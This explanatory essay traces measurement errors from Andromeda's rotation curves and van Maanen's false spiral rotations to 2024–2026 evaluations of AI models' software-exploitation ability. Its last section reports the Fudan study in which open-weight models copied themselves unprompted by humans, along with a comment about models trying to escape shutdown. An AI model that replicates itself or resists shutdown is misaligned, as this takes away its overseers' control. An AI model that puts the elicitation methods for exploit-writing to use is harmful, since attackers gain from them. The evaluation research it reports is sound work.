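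Errors in Mayall's velocities are a likelier cause. Rubin and Ford measured 17 of his 27 clouds again, and his velocities were higher than theirs by an average of 97 kilometres per second on the north-eastern side and 31 on the south-western. Because the north-eastern side is receding relative to the centre and the south-western side is approaching, the errors made rotation look faster on the north-eastern side and slower on the south-western. Given the value that Schwarzschild used for the motion of the whole galaxy, errors of this size would produce a difference of nearly 70 kilometres per second between the sides, which is most of the difference he attributed to M32. Some of the asymmetry may be real, since radio astronomers also found that the two halves of the galaxy rotate differently.

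Schwarzschild's averages used both sides equally, which cancelled much of the error but probably left his speeds about 30 kilometres per second too high. Mayall warned Rubin and Ford against relying on his own velocities, and they did not use them.

### Radio curves and better spectra

Hydrogen gas emits radio waves with a wavelength of 21 centimetres, and much of it lies beyond the visible stars. In 1957 Hendrik van de Hulst and two colleagues used a 25-metre Dutch radio telescope to extend Andromeda's rotation curve to 120 arcminutes. This was the first independent replication, and it used a different kind of instrument and a different signal. But each reading covered a patch of sky 34 arcminutes wide, and so blended gas moving at many speeds.

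Maarten Schmidt showed that a constant mass-to-light ratio fitted the Dutch data satisfactorily, but warned that the data could not determine the ratio in the outermost parts. But when Gérard de Vaucouleurs measured the galaxy's light again in 1958, he found that the ratio at the last radio point was higher than a constant-ratio model allowed (Bosma 2016, *HI in the Outskirts of Nearby Galaxies*).

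By 1966 radio astronomers could take readings from patches 10 arcminutes wide. In *A High-Resolution 21-cm Hydrogen-Line Survey of the Andromeda Nebula*, Roberts found only qualitative agreement with Mayall's velocities. All the Mayall clouds he could compare lay in parts of the galaxy where the gas moved irregularly.

Vera Rubin and Kent Ford used an image tube, an electronic device that amplifies faint light. It cut exposures to about a tenth of their former length, so each cloud typically took 60 to 90 minutes. They measured 67 clouds between 3 and 24 kiloparsecs from the centre, most of them to within about 10 kilometres per second. Another team had recently used a different method to measure gas next to some of the same clouds. The two teams' velocities differed by 1 kilometre per second in one place and by 10 in another, both within the stated errors.

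Rubin and Ford found that rotation speed peaked at about 270 kilometres per second near 10 kiloparsecs from the centre, fell to 206 at 20, and then levelled off, whereas Babcock had reported that the outer half of the galaxy rotated like a wheel. The mass-to-light ratio of everything inside a given distance rose from about 1 at 3 kiloparsecs to 13 at 12, and then hardly changed out to 24, so in the outer half mass grew roughly in proportion to light. Rubin and Ford refused to estimate the mass beyond the last cloud they had measured, and called such extrapolation "clearly a matter of taste".

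Rubin's first paper to conclude that rotation curves are flat appeared in 1978, after several radio astronomers had already found flat curves, according to Tremaine (2017) in *Explaining a few discoveries*. Accounts that credit her with the discovery in 1970 therefore date it too early. Her 1970 curve did contain a hint of flatness. Roberts later pointed out in *The Rotation Curves of Galaxies* that it showed no decline over its last 4 kiloparsecs.

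Radio astronomers disagreed at first, but they settled the matter by observing farther out. In 1973 Emerson and Baldwin, at Cambridge, concluded in *Rotation curve and mass distribution in M31* that a nearly constant mass-to-light ratio agreed well with the observations. Baldwin explained in *The Distribution of Mass to Light Ratio with Radius* that even a large change in the outer mass changes the rotation curve only slightly, so small errors in the measured speeds lead to large errors in the inferred mass.

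In 1975 Roberts and Whitehurst reported the opposite in *Rotation curve and geometry of M31 at large galactocentric distances*. They found an essentially constant speed from 20 to 30 kiloparsecs, which implied a mass-to-light ratio of about 200 or more in that region. Two years later Newton and Emerson published new data that, in Bosma's account, largely confirmed this, so Emerson helped overturn a result from his own 1973 paper. Roberts and Whitehurst thought enough ordinary dwarf stars could have supplied the mass, so they saw no need for a new kind of matter.

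### Was Babcock right?

Bertone and Hooper write that the speeds Babcock measured at large distances were so high that "they are at odds with modern measurements". In *Putting a New Spin on Galaxies*, a history of the episode, Vanderburgh (2014) concludes that Babcock was "both first and correct".

These verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different parts of the report. Bertone and Hooper are judging the measured orbital speeds, while Vanderburgh is judging the finding that Andromeda's speeds do not fall in the Keplerian way and that its outer parts contain more mass than their light suggests. In her short history, Rubin also credits Babcock and Mayall with finding no Keplerian fall, without endorsing their speeds.

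Vanderburgh exaggerates when he writes that Rubin and Ford found "the same result as Babcock". Both curves stayed above a Keplerian one, but only Babcock's showed the outer galaxy rotating like a solid body, with speed proportional to distance from the center. If the speed had doubled between 10 and 20 kiloparsecs, as solid-body rotation requires, the enclosed mass would have increased eightfold, but in Rubin and Ford's results it increased by about 60%.

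The discrepancy that later astronomers confirmed also lay mostly outside the region Babcock measured. It was clearest between 20 and 30 kiloparsecs from the center, and his data ended at about 20. Inside that distance, Schwarzschild could fit Mayall's speeds with a constant mass-to-light ratio, and Rubin and Ford's ratio was level from 12 kiloparsecs outwards. Babcock's speeds were too high, which made the outer disk look far more anomalous than it was. He was right that outer Andromeda has too much mass for its light, but his measurements were weak evidence for it. An astronomer in 1939 who doubted the speeds would have had good reason to doubt the discrepancy too, even though it was real.

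Neither verdict supports Babcock's explanation. Most astronomers now attribute the extra mass to a halo of unseen matter, which he never suggested. He appealed to "new dynamical considerations" without saying what they were. The phrase may sound like modern proposals to change the law of gravity, which Vanderburgh regards as a viable, if unpopular, alternative to dark matter. The astronomer Allan Sandage later credited Babcock with discovering dark matter in Andromeda. Vanderburgh praises Babcock but considers that claim an exaggeration.

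### Thirty years of neglect

Babcock never worked on the rotation of galaxies again, and few astronomers pursued his discrepancy before the 1970s. The astronomer Virginia Trimble, drawing on a letter from Babcock, wrote that the way his colleagues treated him drove him out of the field. In her account, other astronomers heavily criticised his talk at the opening of the McDonald Observatory in Texas in 1939, and he had to publish his thesis in Lick's bulletin instead of the *Astrophysical Journal*.

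Vanderburgh rejects this story. Sandage recalled that Babcock impressed many of the astronomers in Texas, and that Otto Struve, the observatory's director, offered him a job on the spot. In Donald Osterbrock's account, Babcock discussed his curve there with Oort and Lindblad, and everyone agreed that it was important, "but no one had a good explanation". Oort cited Babcock's work the following year in a paper that reported a surprisingly high mass-to-light ratio for another galaxy. Babcock went on to direct the Mount Wilson and Palomar observatories. The Andromeda project was the exception in his career, since he had studied the Sun's spectrum before his thesis and returned to the spectra of stars soon after it.

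Most of the evidence about Babcock's treatment, on both sides, is recollection. Vanderburgh had not seen Trimble quote the letter, and Osterbrock gave no source for his version. In a 1977 interview, Babcock described a milder discouragement. He had discussed the work with Edwin Hubble, whose attitude was "so cold that quite frankly, it turned me off". Vanderburgh suggests that Hubble was wary of any claim about rotating spirals after his dispute with Adriaan van Maanen, whose reports of visible rotation had proved false. Any doubts Hubble had did not last, because he used Babcock's spectra in a 1943 paper on which way spirals turn.

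Mistreatment could not explain the whole delay. Astronomers also did little with the high masses that Zwicky and others found in galaxy clusters, and nobody connected them with Andromeda. Follow-up was slow because observing a single faint cloud could take nights of telescope time. Then astronomers left for weapons work during the war, and afterwards many of the best turned to the structure of stars. Vanderburgh reviewed the US National Science Foundation's annual reports from 1952 to 1970 and found that well under 5% of its astronomy grants went to projects even loosely related to the structure and motions of galaxies.

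He is less convincing when he argues that the evidence barely changed between 1939 and 1970. Babcock measured only a few outer clouds, while Rubin and Ford measured 67 clouds with much smaller errors and found a differently shaped curve. Rubin and Ford also write that for many years Babcock's results were "the starting point" for studies of Andromeda's motions, so astronomers had not simply ignored him. Schwarzschild reconsidered the earlier evidence for a steep outward rise in the mass-to-light ratio and concluded from Mayall's larger set of velocities that no such rise was needed. This gave astronomers a respectable reason to set Babcock's discrepancy aside.

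Astronomers also expected rotation curves to fall. In 1959 de Vaucouleurs reviewed the eight curves then available and concluded that all of them eventually declined towards the Keplerian pattern. Looking at the same data four decades later, Rubin saw "only a scatter of points". Roberts met the same expectation in the 1970s. He told Sidney van den Bergh, who quotes him in *The Early History of Dark Matter* (1999), that audiences received flat rotation curves with scepticism "at best".

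Theory helped change astronomers' minds. In 1973 Jeremiah Ostriker and James Peebles used computer simulations to argue that a disk of stars like the Milky Way's would not keep its shape unless it sat inside a massive halo. A year later two groups, one in the United States and one in Estonia, combined rotation curves with evidence from pairs of galaxies and concluded that galaxies were far more massive than astronomers had thought. By 1975, according to van den Bergh, most astronomers accepted that a lot of mass was missing, though they did not yet know what it was.

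## Van Maanen's rotating spiral nebulae, 1916 to 1935

In 1916 Adriaan van Maanen, a Dutch astronomer at the Mount Wilson Observatory in California, reported that a spiral nebula was visibly turning. Oort and Babcock were each right about something, but nothing in van Maanen's report held up. The rate he measured was wrong, and so was its implication that the nebula was nearby. The conflict between his measurement and other evidence was therefore illusory. His later dispute with Hubble may have left Hubble cool towards Babcock.

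Spiral nebulae are now called spiral galaxies. In 1916 nobody knew how far away they were. Some astronomers believed they were "island universes", separate systems of stars comparable with the Milky Way, while others thought they were smaller and much closer. If a spiral moved visibly between two photographs taken a few years apart, it could hardly be an island universe, because at such distances even a very fast motion would be too small to see.

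### How van Maanen measured rotation

Measuring tiny shifts on photographs was van Maanen's job, and he was good at it. Berendzen and Shamieh, in *Maanen, Adriaan van*, a biographical entry, report that he studied the distances of more than 500 stars, with an average probable error of 0.006 arcseconds in the angles he measured. (An arcsecond is a sixtieth of an arcminute.)

To look for rotation, Van Maanen placed two photographic plates of the same spiral in a stereocomparator, an instrument for viewing two plates together. He lined up the images of ordinary stars around the spiral, then used a movable thread to measure how far each bright knot had shifted relative to those stars. For the spiral M101, he measured 87 knots on two pairs of plates. According to Timberlake's *Defusing the Diffusion of Incorrect Knowledge*, the photographs dated from 1899 to 1915.

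Van Maanen reported that knots 5 arcminutes from the nebula's centre were moving by about 0.022 arcseconds a year. A circle of that radius has a circumference of 1,885 arcseconds, so a knot would take about 85,000 years to complete it, which is the rotation period he gave.

On the Mount Wilson plates that Hubble later measured, a thousandth of a millimetre corresponded to 0.027 arcseconds, and fifteen years of motion would shift a knot by about 0.011 millimetres. Hubble put the uncertainty of his own measurements at about 0.002 millimetres, so a real shift of this size should have been distinguishable from random error. But a systematic error of a hundredth of a millimetre would have looked like rotation. The knots were also hazy, so van Maanen's record with stars was a poor guide to his accuracy with spirals.

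### From a rotation to a distance

Astronomers could already measure how fast some spirals rotate from the Doppler shifts in their spectra. *The Island Universe Theory*, a history of the subject, reports that Max Wolf found speeds of 100 kilometres per second in the spiral M81 in 1914, and that Francis Pease later found a difference of about 200 between two parts of M33. Combining such a speed with a shift across the sky gives a distance:

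speed = 4.74 × shift × distance

Here the speed is in kilometres per second, the shift in arcseconds per year and the distance in parsecs. If M101 rotates at 200 kilometres per second and shifts by 0.02 arcseconds a year, it is about 2,100 parsecs away, or 7,000 light-years. An island universe would have to be much farther away.

M101 is 20.9 million light-years (about 6.4 million parsecs) away, according to Messier Objects' *Messier 101*. At that distance, van Maanen's shift would require a speed of about 607,000 kilometres per second, twice the speed of light. At 200 kilometres per second, the true shift would be about 0.000007 arcseconds a year, some 3,000 times smaller than he reported. Over fifteen years, it would move a knot by about four millionths of a millimetre on the plate.

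At the distances proposed at the time, the rotations did not always imply speeds faster than light, although accounts of the episode often give this as the reason they counted against island universes. Heber Curtis of the Lick Observatory, the leading defender of island universes, put Andromeda about 500,000 light-years away. At that distance, a shift of 0.02 arcseconds a year corresponds to 14,500 kilometres per second, or only 5% of the speed of light, but that is still about seventy times faster than the spectra suggested.

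### Shapley's use of the rotations

Harlow Shapley, van Maanen's friend and colleague at Mount Wilson, discussed the size of the universe with Curtis at a meeting in Washington in April 1920. Berendzen and Shamieh write that Shapley cited the rotations at the meeting as proof that spirals are relatively near. But the main part of the script Shapley spoke from, which Hoskin printed in *The 'Great Debate'* (1976), does not mention the rotations.

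Shapley did use the rotations in his longer paper in *The Scale of the Universe* (Shapley and Curtis, 1921), published after the meeting. He wrote that they "appear fatal" to the idea that spirals are galaxies comparable with the Milky Way, and that van Maanen's new measurements of M33 corroborated the earlier ones of M101 and M81. His case also rested on his estimate that the Milky Way was 300,000 light-years across, ten times Curtis's figure. Spirals of that size would have to be so distant that the novae seen in them would be impossibly bright.

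In 1918 Shapley called the spirals "members of the galactic organization", but by 1920 he thought they were probably outside the Milky Way. Many histories also say that he placed them inside it. He concluded from van Maanen's measurements that the bright spirals were too close to be galaxies like ours.

Curtis accepted Shapley's reasoning but doubted the measurement. He wrote that if different observers agreed over the next quarter-century on average motions of 0.01 arcseconds a year or more, astronomers would have to abandon the island-universe theory. He didn't think they could yet reliably measure even 0.048 arcseconds a year in such hazy objects, and van Maanen's figure for M101 was less than half that.

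Curtis was right, but his caution was selective. Trimble (1995) notes in *The 1920 Shapley-Curtis Discussion* that Curtis trusted a calibration based on only four new stars in the Milky Way when it supported his view, and put too much faith in tiny measured angles when they contradicted Shapley's distances.

### Lundmark measures the same plates

In 1923 van Maanen argued that no fault in his telescope, photographs, stereocomparator or measuring method could explain the motions. The same year, the British physicist James Jeans objected that gravity could not produce them.

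The Swedish astronomer Knut Lundmark checked more directly by remeasuring van Maanen's plates of M33 at Mount Wilson's offices in Pasadena. He used the same stereocomparator, which carried a notice telling people to consult van Maanen before using it. This reanalysis could expose errors van Maanen had made in reading the plates, but not faults in the plates themselves.

Sources disagree about what Lundmark found. Trimble says Lundmark found no rotation, and Timberlake says he found no systematic motions. According to *The Island Universe Theory*, Lundmark measured more than 400 points and found shifts less than a tenth as large as van Maanen's. Their directions and relative sizes matched van Maanen's well. Berendzen and Shamieh also report a rotation about one-tenth as large as van Maanen's. If the second account is correct, something on the plates may have produced a small false rotation,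 but over nine-tenths of van Maanen's result came from the way he measured the plates.

Lundmark's work did not end the dispute. The knutlundmark.se page *van maanen feud* describes his 1927 paper as moderate in tone and his result as "not a result disastrous for van Maanen". Shapley recalled decades later that Lundmark could not verify van Maanen's figures but was too much of a gentleman to criticise them in public.

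By then most of the evidence favoured island universes. By the end of 1924 Hubble had found 22 Cepheids in M33. These are pulsating stars whose periods reveal their true brightness, and therefore their distance. They put M33 about 285,000 parsecs away, which is an underestimate by modern standards but was enough to place it outside the Milky Way. At that distance, van Maanen's rate would mean a speed of around 28,000 kilometres per second.

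Timberlake uses the episode to teach students that scientists sometimes discard data that conflict with a theory they trust, and that they should look for independent reasons to do so. Astronomers had good reason by 1924 to disbelieve the rotations, but they did not settle whether van Maanen had measured them wrongly until 1935.

### Hubble's remeasurement in 1935

Hubble at first ignored van Maanen's work in public, but privately he tried and failed to attribute the rotations to random error. The American Institute of Physics' *Evidence that Supported Doubts that Spiral Nebulae are Separate Galaxies* explains that random errors would have made some spirals appear to turn one way and some the other, whereas van Maanen had found seven that all turned the same way relative to their arms. If each direction had been a coin toss, the chance of all seven agreeing would have been 1 in 64.

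Hubble (1935), in *Angular Rotations of Spiral Nebulae*, called the rotations "the outstanding discrepancy" in the view that spirals lie outside the Milky Way. He remeasured four of the spirals, generally using two early and two late plates of each, with about 20 reference stars and 50 points in the spiral. Van Maanen had used most of the early plates himself. For M33, only one early plate was good enough, so Hubble compared it with two recent ones.

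The table gives Hubble's results in thousandths of a millimetre. The predicted shifts are what van Maanen's rates would have produced over the same number of years.

| Spiral | Years, average of two pairs | Observed | Predicted | Years, longest pair | Observed | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M81 | 15 | −2.0 | +16 | 22 | −2.5 | +23 |
| M51 | 23 | +1.5 | +16 | 23 | +1.5 | +16 |
| M33 | 22 | 0.0 | +17 | 23 | −0.1 | +18 |
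| M101 | 16.5 | +0.6 | +13 | 23 | 0.0 | +19 |
| Mean | 19.1 | 0.0 | +15.5 | 22.8 | −0.3 | +19.0 |

The uncertainty is about 2 in these units, so every observed shift is consistent with zero or nearly so, while the average predicted shift is nearly eight times the uncertainty. Hubble's colleagues Seth Nicholson and Walter Baade also measured some of the plates of M81 and M51 and agreed with him. Hubble then compared the plates taken furthest apart in time by eye, switching quickly between them, and saw no rotation, though rotation at van Maanen's rates should have been visible.

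Because Hubble and van Maanen had used several of the same plates, Hubble concluded that one of them must have made systematic measurement errors. To check his own method, he had included stars with known motions, which gave some direct evidence that his measurements had no serious systematic error.

Van Maanen replied in a note printed immediately after Hubble's. He conceded that it was desirable to view his earlier motions "with reserve", but did not retract them. He already had some reason to doubt them, because his later measurements gave rotations only half as large. Berendzen and Shamieh write that both men's papers described the rotations as incorrect, which is hard to reconcile with van Maanen's guarded wording. The American Institute of Physics believes that Hubble, van Maanen and the observatory's editor negotiated the wording, because the editor wanted colleagues to settle their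 differences before publishing.

The spirals do rotate, but van Maanen apparently had even the direction wrong. Timberlake reports that van Maanen found the outer ends of M101's arms leading the rotation. Hubble later showed that in nearly all spirals the outer ends trail. Decades later, astronomers used a network of radio telescopes to measure M33's rotation directly from its motion across the sky, as Universe Today's *Sideways Motion of a Galaxy Measured* describes.

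### Why the repeated results did not confirm each other

Van Maanen eventually reported motions in seven spirals by one account and nine by another. Each new spiral seemed to strengthen the case, and Shapley treated the M33 result as support for those from M101 and M81. But van Maanen had measured them all himself in the same way, so a fault in his measuring could affect every result. Their agreement made random error less likely, but not systematic error. Measuring more knots would not have helped if he tended to misplace the thread in the same direction around every spiral.

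The rates were also suspiciously similar. Hubble's predicted shifts imply that van Maanen had found between 0.019 and 0.029 arcseconds a year in all four spirals, with almost identical values for M33 and M101. Modern measurements put M101 more than seven times as far away as M33, so M101 would have to rotate more than seven times as fast to show the same shift. A measuring error, however, could easily be about the same size on every plate. Astronomers in 1921 could not make this comparison because they did not know the distances.

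Van Maanen sought a second opinion in 1916 by having Nicholson, a meticulous observer, measure half the points on M101, and he later claimed support from other observers. This was better than relying on his own measurements alone, but Nicholson was checking the same plates. In a private talk, Hubble attacked the claim that others had corroborated the rotations. Hubble's choice of Nicholson to help him in 1935 was pointed, since readers could now see that the man who had checked the first result found no rotation in M81.

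### What went wrong

Nobody has established how van Maanen made the error. The American Institute of Physics thinks he saw what he expected to see, despite taking "impressive precautions", and Timberlake agrees. The shape of a spiral suggests rotation, so he had some reason to expect it even in M101. But according to a University of Alabama astronomy page, he followed all the rules for keeping subjective effects out of measurements, and later work failed to find his mistake.

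The evidence fits poorly with a fault in the plates or the stereocomparator, which would clear van Maanen of seeing what he wanted to see. Lundmark used the same plates and instrument and found a far smaller rotation, or none, and Hubble found none on many of the same early plates. Trimble therefore rules out the plates and the equipment, and adds that "nobody has ever been quite sure what van Maanen did wrong".

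Van Maanen made a similar error with the Sun. George Ellery Hale, Mount Wilson's founder, had been trying since 1908 to measure the Sun's general magnetic field from minute shifts in its spectral lines, and van Maanen was responsible for working out the results. He first got about 50 gauss and later about 20, but the true strength is about 1. Decades later, Jan Stenflo analysed the plates by computer and found that van Maanen's visual measurements had apparently contained systematic errors. Van Maanen may have been finding what Hale hoped for, but a fixed habit in judging the position of a faint, blurred image would explain the result equally well.

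## Low scores on 2024 hacking tests that better tools raised

Van Maanen reported a rotation that didn't exist, but a measurement can also miss a real effect. This happened in 2024, when researchers at Meta got reassuring results from tests of how well language models could exploit flaws in software. Two months later, two researchers at Google gave one of the same models better tools and more attempts, and its score on one group of tests rose from 0.05 to 1.00, the maximum.

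### Meta's test and Google's rerun

In *CyberSecEval 2*, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024) gave each model short programs with deliberate flaws and asked it for an input that exploited each flaw. Most of the programs came from a random generator, so the model could not have memorised the answers. The generator also produced a working solution for each one, which proved that the task was possible. The team used each model's default settings, asked every question several times and averaged the scores.

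None of the models did well. Most scored zero on the buffer overflow tests, which involve putting more data into part of a program's memory than it can hold. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that language models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states", but they expected scores to improve as models got better at reasoning and writing code.

Using random programs guarded against inflated scores, and averaging reduced random error, but neither could reveal a fault that lowered every score. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero, which looks for security flaws in widely used software, thought the test had such a fault because the model had to reply with only its answer. It could not write out its reasoning, run the program or correct a near miss, as a human expert would.

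Glazunov and Brand built a system called Naptime that let the model look through the code, do calculations and watch the program run, and that checked automatically whether an attempt had worked. They also reran Meta's tests with the original prompt to see how much their changes mattered.

The table gives the scores of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which Meta had also tested. Where the model had twenty attempts at a task, only the best counted. The memory corruption tests cover a wider range of memory faults than the buffer overflow tests. The last column gives the results after Glazunov and Brand corrected a mistake in some of the programs.

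| Set-up | Buffer overflow | Memory corruption | Memory corruption, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's published score | 0.05 | 0.16 | not tested |
| Rerun, one attempt | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Better crash detection, one attempt | not tested | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Twenty attempts without tools | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| One attempt with tools | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Twenty attempts with tools | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.55 |

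The rerun came close to Meta's published scores, so a change in the model cannot explain the later gains. But the restrictive format lowered the scores both times, so the rerun alone could not have revealed the problem.

On the buffer overflow tests, most of the improvement came from tools. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.71 in one attempt with tools and 0.20 in twenty attempts without them. The 0.20 came entirely from half marks for partial solutions.

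On the memory corruption tests, part of the gain came from better crash detection rather than from tools or extra attempts. When Glazunov and Brand added software that detects crashes more reliably, the score for a single attempt doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, apparently because the original test had been missing some successes. Adding tools then raised the single-attempt score only a little but raised the best score out of twenty attempts a lot.

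Glazunov and Brand also found an error that raised scores. Some of the memory corruption programs had an easy solution that Meta's team had not intended. After Glazunov and Brand removed it, GPT-4 Turbo's best score fell from 0.76 to 0.55. Their introduction still gives 0.76 as the new top score, and compares it with Meta's top score of 0.24, which came from a different model, instead of GPT-4 Turbo's own 0.16. They also claim an improvement of up to twenty times, but that figure compares Meta's average on the buffer overflow tests with the best of many attempts.

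Even with the improved set-up, some models scored below their ability. With tools and twenty attempts, Google's smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash scored only 0.26 on the buffer overflow tests. Glazunov and Brand had kept Meta's prompt, which did not state that the model needed to exploit a flaw. When they added a sentence saying so, the score rose to 0.72.

### What the low scores got wrong

Google followed Meta's procedure and got nearly the same scores, so Meta's numbers were accurate in that sense. But it was a mistake to treat them as a measure of what the models could do.

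Meta's conclusion about real attacks held up better, at least for a while. Bhatt and colleagues had designed the tests so that solving them reliably would be "a significant breakthrough" in exploiting software. GPT-4 Turbo with tools solved one group of tests completely, yet Glazunov and Brand called this kind of work "admittedly rather basic". They pointed out that a test program always contains a flaw, whereas much of a security researcher's job is finding the right place to look. They thought the tools would have to improve substantially to make a meaningful difference to that job.

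Naptime had grown into Big Sleep, a joint project with Google DeepMind. That autumn, Google Project Zero (2024) announced that Big Sleep had found a previously unknown, exploitable flaw in real software, the widely used database engine SQLite. The developers fixed it the day they heard about it, before it reached an official release. The team then tried to find the same flaw by fuzzing, the standard automated method of feeding a program huge numbers of varied inputs, but had not found it after 150 hours of processor time.

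The successful run used Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had scored 0.01 on the buffer overflow tests in June with one attempt and no tools. Few readers of that score would have expected the model to find a real flaw within months. But the team had given it recent changes to SQLite's code as a starting point, and thought a fuzzer tailored to a particular program would probably be at least as effective.

Walker (2025), in *A summer of security*, wrote in July that Big Sleep had found several more real flaws, including one in SQLite that only attackers had known about. Google's threat intelligence staff supplied information that helped find it. Google had released newer models by then, so this is weaker evidence about what the 2024 models could do. Kovacs (2026), in *Google*, describes Google's later finding that flaws discovered by AI were more likely to let an attacker run code remotely.

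### An error with a known direction

Weak elicitation is a systematic error that can only lower a score, whereas the direction of most of the astronomers' errors wasn't known in advance. In 1937, for example, nobody could have said whether a mistake in the Hubble constant had made Zwicky's mass-to-light ratio too high or too low.

First reports of low and high scores therefore need different corrections. Readers should ask how far better tools or a larger budget might raise a low score, and whether the successes behind a high score were genuine. If they were, the lack of a repeat test alone is no reason to mark the high score down.

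We can know that a score is too low without knowing by how much. On the buffer overflow tests, tools raised GPT-4 Turbo's score for a single attempt from 0.02 to 0.71, but they raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's only from 0.01 to 0.04. Adding tools can even lower a score. On the corrected memory corruption tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.27 in one attempt without tools and 0.22 with them. Glazunov and Brand noted that a model has to manage many steps correctly to benefit from the tools.

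A score that has stopped rising doesn't prove that a model has reached its limit either. On the corrected tests, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.32 without tools after both ten and twenty attempts, but reached 0.55 with tools. Treating 0.32 as its limit would have been similar to the mistake Emerson and Baldwin made about Andromeda.

### How scores rise with computing budget

Even when models have good tools, evaluators must decide when to stop them. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, describes tests in which the institute and the security company Irregular gave models much larger token budgets than usual. In AISI's tests, the success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled.

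AISI illustrates the effect with a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The token budget doubles between four and five times over that range, and each doubling adds about five percentage points. An evaluator who stopped at 2 million tokens would report that the model almost always fails. An attacker could easily afford the larger budget, since AISI's runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 each on average. Evaluators pay far more in total because they need many tasks and several runs of each.

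A token budget that was adequate for older models can be too small for newer ones, so using the same small budget every year can hide part of the progress. AISI and Irregular found that until late 2025 extra budget rarely changed the results much, because models got stuck early. Newer models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. In a later analysis, AISI estimated that hacking ability among the leading models of the past year had grown about 60% faster when measured with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million.

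AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* separates the effects of better models and larger token budgets. The institute tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved scores by up to 59%. The choice of model mattered much more than the budget over this range. Scores had not levelled off at 100 million tokens, and AISI saw the same with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model it tested in April 2026.

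*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* shows that all ten models tested on 71 shorter hacking tasks were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. The evaluators told the models whether each answer was correct, so a model could try again after a wrong one. This feedback resembles Naptime's automatic checking, and the results may not carry over to attacks where success is harder to recognise.

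Sometimes a larger budget barely helps. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that ran out of tokens on about 81% of the tasks it failed in one hacking benchmark. A substantially larger budget brought negligible improvement, and the testers suspected that the model had been using its tokens unproductively. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), more spending raised scores on hacking tasks, though unevenly, and brought no meaningful improvement on a set of defensive tasks. So evaluators can't assume that a model that ran out of tokens would have succeeded with more. They have to test it at several budgets and see whether the score is still rising.

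### Whose ability does the score measure?

A sceptic could object that GPT-4 Turbo had not improved between April and June 2024, and that the higher scores measured the engineering skill of Google's security experts. This kind of engineering can make a large difference. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that two weeks of work on prompts and tools raised one model's score on hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved set-up also needed only about 13% as many tokens to reach a 25% success rate. In its study with Irregular, AISI said it could not tell precisely how much of the result came from the model and how much from the software around it.

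But an attacker can do the same engineering. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends drawing out about as much ability from a model as a motivated bad actor could. If a model and a set of tools can do damage together, the risk is the same whichever contributes more. Google has already seen attackers using several AI agents together to speed up intrusions, according to Arghire's *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (November 2026). Raising the budget takes even less skill, and AISI notes that the gains in its simulated network attack required no technical sophistication from the operator.

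The model still matters, even with good engineering. With the same tools and twenty attempts at each buffer overflow task, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.21 and GPT-4 Turbo scored 1.00. If the scores had depended mostly on the tools, they should have been closer, although the vague prompt probably lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's score.

The objection is stronger when readers compare models that different teams have tested. A developer whose testers work harder may make its model look more dangerous than a competitor's equally capable one. It also matters which attackers the evaluators have in mind. Few criminals have Project Zero's expertise, but they could use tools that someone else has built and published. Google DeepMind concedes that there is no clear point at which testers have done enough, because they could always improve something further. Readers need to know how much skill, time and money went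 into a high score to judge who could repeat it.

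## The December 2024 report that AI models can copy themselves

In December 2024, four computer scientists at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two freely available AI models could copy themselves without human help. Critics mostly accepted the study's success rates but doubted that the test measured the ability named in the paper's title. In Meta's case, by contrast, better tools soon raised the low hacking scores.

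### What the Fudan team measured

*Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. Both companies publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the models. A copy of a commercial model such as OpenAI's would still depend on the company's servers and stop when the company switched them off.

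The researchers connected each model to a program that carried out the model's commands and returned the results. One folder held the model's weights, the program's code and scripts for starting both. The researchers told the system to "replicate yourself as a running instance on the local device" and then did not intervene.

A trial counted as a success if the system created a copy of itself that worked the same way, kept running and did not depend on the original. Qwen2.5 succeeded in nine trials out of ten and Llama 3.1 in five. Neither model ever refused. In three failed trials, Llama 3.1 did not work out what making a copy required, and in another a system shut down its own model by mistake.

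Ten trials leave a lot of random error. By a standard calculation, Qwen2.5's true success rate could be from about 60% to 98%, and Llama 3.1's from 24% to 76%. But Llama 3.1 would be able to copy itself even if its true rate were 24%.

These trials took place on a single isolated machine. The team reports that a system had earlier copied itself from one computer to another over a local network, but gives no success rate for that.

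### Which red line?

Pan and colleagues warned in their abstract that AI systems might eventually "form an AI species and collude with each other against human beings". In the press, eWeek's *AI Goes Rogue?* (2025) described the result as an unsettling breakthrough.

*Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, called the self-copying task "rather trivial" because it mostly involved copying files and starting programs, which language models already did well. The essay still accepted that the paper had plausibly demonstrated a real ability. It also pointed out that METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, sets a higher bar for "autonomous replication and adaptation" by requiring a model to earn money and use it to obtain more computing power.

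Commenters made similar points in an Effective Altruism Forum thread named after the paper, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. One wrote that the system could copy itself only within a machine it could already access, and would need money or the ability to hack other servers to spread like a virus. Another noted that ordinary computer viruses have long copied themselves. A commenter who disagreed found the result more worrying when combined with separate evidence that models sometimes try to escape when they face shutdown.

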